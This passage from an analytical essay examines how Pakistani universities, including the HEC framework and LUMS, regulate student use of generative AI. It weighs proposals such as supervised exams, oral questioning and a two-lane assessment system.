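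It allows students to use AI to brainstorm, understand concepts and improve the language of their writing. It forbids them from using AI to invent or alter data, and warns that using it to complete an assignment or thesis could have serious consequences. Students must declare which tool they used and why, and they cannot list AI as an author. A student who uses AI without permission may get a zero, a misconduct report or both.

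The framework leaves most of the details to the universities. Instructors must state in the course outline when students may use AI, and universities must decide how students should cite it. A supervisor who finds that a thesis breaks the rules may ask the student to revise it, and refers the case to a departmental committee if the new version still breaks them. The committee bases the penalty on how serious the offence is.

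Under one rule, universities may accept less than 5 per cent generated text if reliable detection tools are available, in addition to the existing limits on copied text. This conflicts with the permission to improve language. If a student wrote a whole thesis and asked ChatGPT to correct the English, almost every sentence might change, and a detector could report far more than 5 per cent. The chance to revise protects students from one inaccurate score, but also lets a cheater rewrite the text until the score falls. Because the limit depends on reliable tools being available, a university could decide that no tool is reliable enough and never apply it.

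It is doubtful whether this version was ever in force. Its text says universities "shall" incorporate the rules, but *The Unseen Co-Author* describes the HEC's framework as a draft and discusses what would happen if the commission adopted it. Iqbal still called the framework a draft in June 2026, as did Hassan in November.

The draft that Hassan describes instead asks universities to separate permitted, restricted and prohibited uses, and says that a detection report alone should not determine a student's guilt. Digital Rights Foundation's *HEC’s new policy; Use of AI would not work for students now* confirms this safeguard and adds that students would have to declare which tools they used and why. These terms are clearly better than a 5 per cent limit, although a university can adopt the same safeguard without waiting for the HEC.

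Most teachers may not know the rules. Iqbal reports a survey from Islamabad in which only 34 per cent of faculty had read the HEC framework and 74 per cent followed European rules instead. He does not say who ran the survey or how many people answered. The survey also found that 100 per cent of students wanted to use AI without restrictions, which is hard to believe of any large group. Still, it is plausible that many teachers have not read the framework, which is a draft and leaves most decisions to them.

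### The return to exam halls at LUMS

A committee at LUMS published draft recommendations in June 2025 that give instructors three policies to choose from (LUMS, 2025). The first bans generative AI for the whole course. The second encourages it, provided that students document their prompts, the output and their edits. The third allows students to use AI to brainstorm, outline and check grammar, but not to write drafts or whole sentences.

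The draft treats three things as misconduct: using AI where the instructor forbids it, presenting its output as one's own, and failing to disclose its use where required. Aga Khan University's *Guidance for Teaching and Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* similarly lets faculty decide what AI use to allow but requires them to tell students. This allows for differences between subjects, but the same grammar check can be acceptable in one course and misconduct in another, so students have to remember a separate policy for each course.

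In March 2026, Nazir wrote that professors at LUMS were going back to exam halls and replacing take-home assignments and exams with supervised ones. Students had found ways around the university's anti-plagiarism software, and he had seen pervasive use of AI in English essays over the previous three years. He thinks the change is justified for now, but calls it a coping mechanism and not a comprehensive strategy.

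Nazir also complains that there are no data on how much AI-assisted cheating takes place at Pakistani institutions or how many students they have penalised for it. He does not say how many LUMS courses have changed their exams. Without such figures, LUMS could not tell whether the exam halls reduced cheating or merely moved it to the remaining assignments. Universities could start by publishing how many cases they investigate and how many they uphold.

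### What Pakistani educators propose

M Nadeem Nadir, an educationist in Kasur, proposes that students write in class. In *Dangers of cognitive offloading*, Nadir (2026) argues that homework has become futile because chatbots do it, and that teachers cannot flag every AI-assisted submission. Students seem more capable than they are until they do badly in the final exams, and some cheat in class tests to hide the gap. Supervised writing would expose it early, while the teacher can still help.

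Supervised writing works well for a short essay if the teacher controls the students' phones. It does not work for a research paper, which takes weeks to write and which Ismat Abbas considers crucial for learning about research and theory. Supervised writing could also make students memorise even more if the questions only test recall of facts. It would change little because exams already carry most course marks, and it would not affect the final-year thesis.

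Oral questioning can cover a thesis, but it is limited by the same shortage of time as the oral exams Hoodbhoy proposed. Hassan points out that a lecturer with 300 students cannot question them all without support that the university must budget for. A lecturer could instead question a random tenth of the class after each assignment, which would take five hours at ten minutes per student. A student who cheated on five assignments would have a 41 per cent chance of being questioned about at least one of them. This might deter cheating if the penalty were serious, but students who are nervous or speak poor English could fail to explain honest work. Teachers could reduce this risk by letting students answer in Urdu.

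Other educators would change the assignments. LUMS suggests having students hand in work in stages, keep a record of their false starts and connect the material to their own experience. Iqbal's report recommends that teachers grade version histories, rough drafts and reflections. Ismat Abbas says teachers already use case studies and surprise quizzes. The quizzes are hard to cheat on because students cannot prepare answers in advance. The other suggestions are less secure because a chatbot can invent false starts and personal experiences as easily as it can write the essay. Marking work in stages is still good teaching because students get advice before the deadline, but it gives overworked lecturers more to read.

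In *The Old Fear Of New Technology* (The Friday Times, 2026), Fareed Ahmad Kakar argues against banning AI. He is responding to a professor who threatened on LinkedIn to fail any student caught using it, and he compares the threat to earlier fears about radio and television in schools. Kakar would ask what students should be able to do when AI is always available, which is a useful question for a course in marketing or programming. But radio could not write a student's essay, so the comparison does not show that teachers can adapt their assessments as easily this time.

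The HEC wants students to learn to use AI. According to Dawn's *HEC makes AI course mandatory for all degree programmes from 2026* (2026), every undergraduate and postgraduate must now take a three-credit AI course. Faisal (2026), in *HEC Adds AI Prompt-Writing Test to Pakistan's Mandatory Skills Exam*, reports that a national test for final-year computing students in January 2027 will include a scored prompt-writing task. It would be odd for universities to teach these skills and then ban students from using them in every other course.

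Iqbal's report describes a "two-lane" system. In the first lane, students take supervised written exams and oral exams without AI. In the second, they use AI openly, and teachers grade their prompts and comment on their reasoning. This is the most convincing of the proposals, because the university no longer has to detect AI in the second lane and can use the first to test what students know unaided. It works only if students must pass both lanes. Otherwise, good marks for AI-assisted work could make up for knowing very little.

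The report also proposes letting students use AI in some parts of a thesis, such as the literature review, but not in others, such as the discussion and conclusions. Students write all of these parts at home, so the university would still have to detect AI in the parts where it is not allowed.

Some writers would rather address why students turn to AI. Mahboob Ahmad, who has a doctorate in literature, blames boring classes and outdated curricula. Ahmad (2023), in *A brave new world*, says that using AI for help is like using Google and is not cheating, though he accepts that some students have it do their work. In his view, AI removes the need to think only for students who would cheat in any system. This is too optimistic, because Zohan Ali clearly wants to understand physics and is still tempted by quick answers when he has too much homework.

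Ali's experience fits better with the view of Saeed, who blames heavy workloads and rushed explanations. Research by Abbas and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying Perception-Based Student Success with Generative AI* (2025), offers some support for this view. They found that university students with more work and less time used ChatGPT more. This does not prove that overwork causes cheating, because the study looked at ChatGPT use in general, and busy students may simply need more explanations. But setting fewer assignments would be easy to try. It would remove one reason to cheat and give lecturers more time to discuss each piece of work with the student who wrote it.
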